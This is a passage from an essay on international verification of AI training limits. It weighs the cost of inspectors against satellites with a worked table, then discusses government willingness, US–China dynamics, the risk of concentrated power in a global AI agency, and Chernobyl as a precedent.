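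| Expected yearly cost to A | Satellites and spies | With inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 0.10 × 0.70 × 100 = 7.0 | 0.10 × 0.40 × 100 = 4.0 |
| False alarms | 0.90 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.8 | 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 |
| Extra running cost | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lost secrets | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 8.8 | 7.4 |

The inspectors leave A better off by 1.4 units a year. They would still be worthwhile if they cost twice as much to run, or if they removed none of the false alarms. But if the harm to A from lost secrets were more than 3.4 units instead of 2, satellites alone would be better. A state that trains models in the buildings where it does intelligence work could therefore reasonably refuse inspections that a state with separate buildings would accept.

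The ranking also reverses if the chance of a forbidden run is below about 5%, since there is then too little cheating for the inspectors to find. This threshold assumes the inspectors don't deter anyone. If they cut the chance from 10% to 5%, the total cost with inspectors falls to 5.45, and A could lose secrets worth up to 5.35 before satellites alone became the better choice.

### Whether governments would accept it

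Lewis doubts that the conditions for any agreement exist. American and Soviet leaders shared a fear because they remembered the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis. He sees no such shared fear of AI. He also thinks that each additional participant makes agreement harder, which would make the UN the wrong place to begin. He warns that China may negotiate in order to slow the United States, and writes that in earlier arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

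His point about numbers is a good argument for starting with two countries, but it doesn't count against having inspectors. Negotiators can also test a proposed threshold before they sign, by working out which of each side's planned runs it would stop. The lack of a shared fear is harder to answer. War on the Rocks points out that great powers are also reluctant to limit a technology whose military value they can't yet judge. They have also let older limits lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

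In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Trump quickly rejected the idea, according to Business Standard. Yet his administration had already blocked two models and asked companies to withhold others from an ally, so it evidently accepts government control over AI when Washington exercises it. An American president might therefore be more interested in inspectors as a way to see inside Chinese data centres than as a form of global regulation, though he would still have to let them into American ones.

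According to Lewis, Beijing seems to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing development. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Beijing's position is a serious obstacle to MIRI's very low limit on training, but a much smaller one to an agreement that only requires states to declare large training runs. Declarations would do less to prevent a dangerous model, but they would give inspectors some experience before anyone negotiated a limit.

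Some people who fear AI may also fear the body that controls it. An agency that can stop a training run could favour its leading members, keep poorer countries from catching up, or obey whichever government captured it. Its register of the world's chips would also help a saboteur choose targets.

Power can still become concentrated without the agency. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the AI companies now need American government approval for their lists of partners with access to their most capable cyber models, though a White House official called participation voluntary. One government holds that power, and foreigners have no vote on how it is used.

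A global agency would still be more dangerous in one respect, because its bans would apply everywhere, while people whom Washington cuts off can look for a developer in another country. States could reduce this danger by forbidding the agency to train or keep models, letting a separate court overrule it, and making its emergency powers expire unless members renew them. These safeguards suit an inspectorate much better than a single international AI project, which would have to hold the most powerful models itself.

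Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 supports this. By September governments had adopted a convention requiring states to give early warning of nuclear accidents, and it took effect in October. But a crisis doesn't necessarily produce inspections. The convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994 and relies on states reviewing each other's reports. The test ban agreed nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had no inspectors.

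The Hugging Face attack hasn't led to an international inspectorate either. In Congress it strengthened calls for mandatory incident reports and for a way to shut down dangerous models, which would be national measures. A worse incident might change more minds, but it would leave governments little time to design anything and might do irreversible damage. A and B should therefore draft their inspection rules and run joint trials beforehand, so that they have a tested plan if a crisis makes them willing to adopt one.
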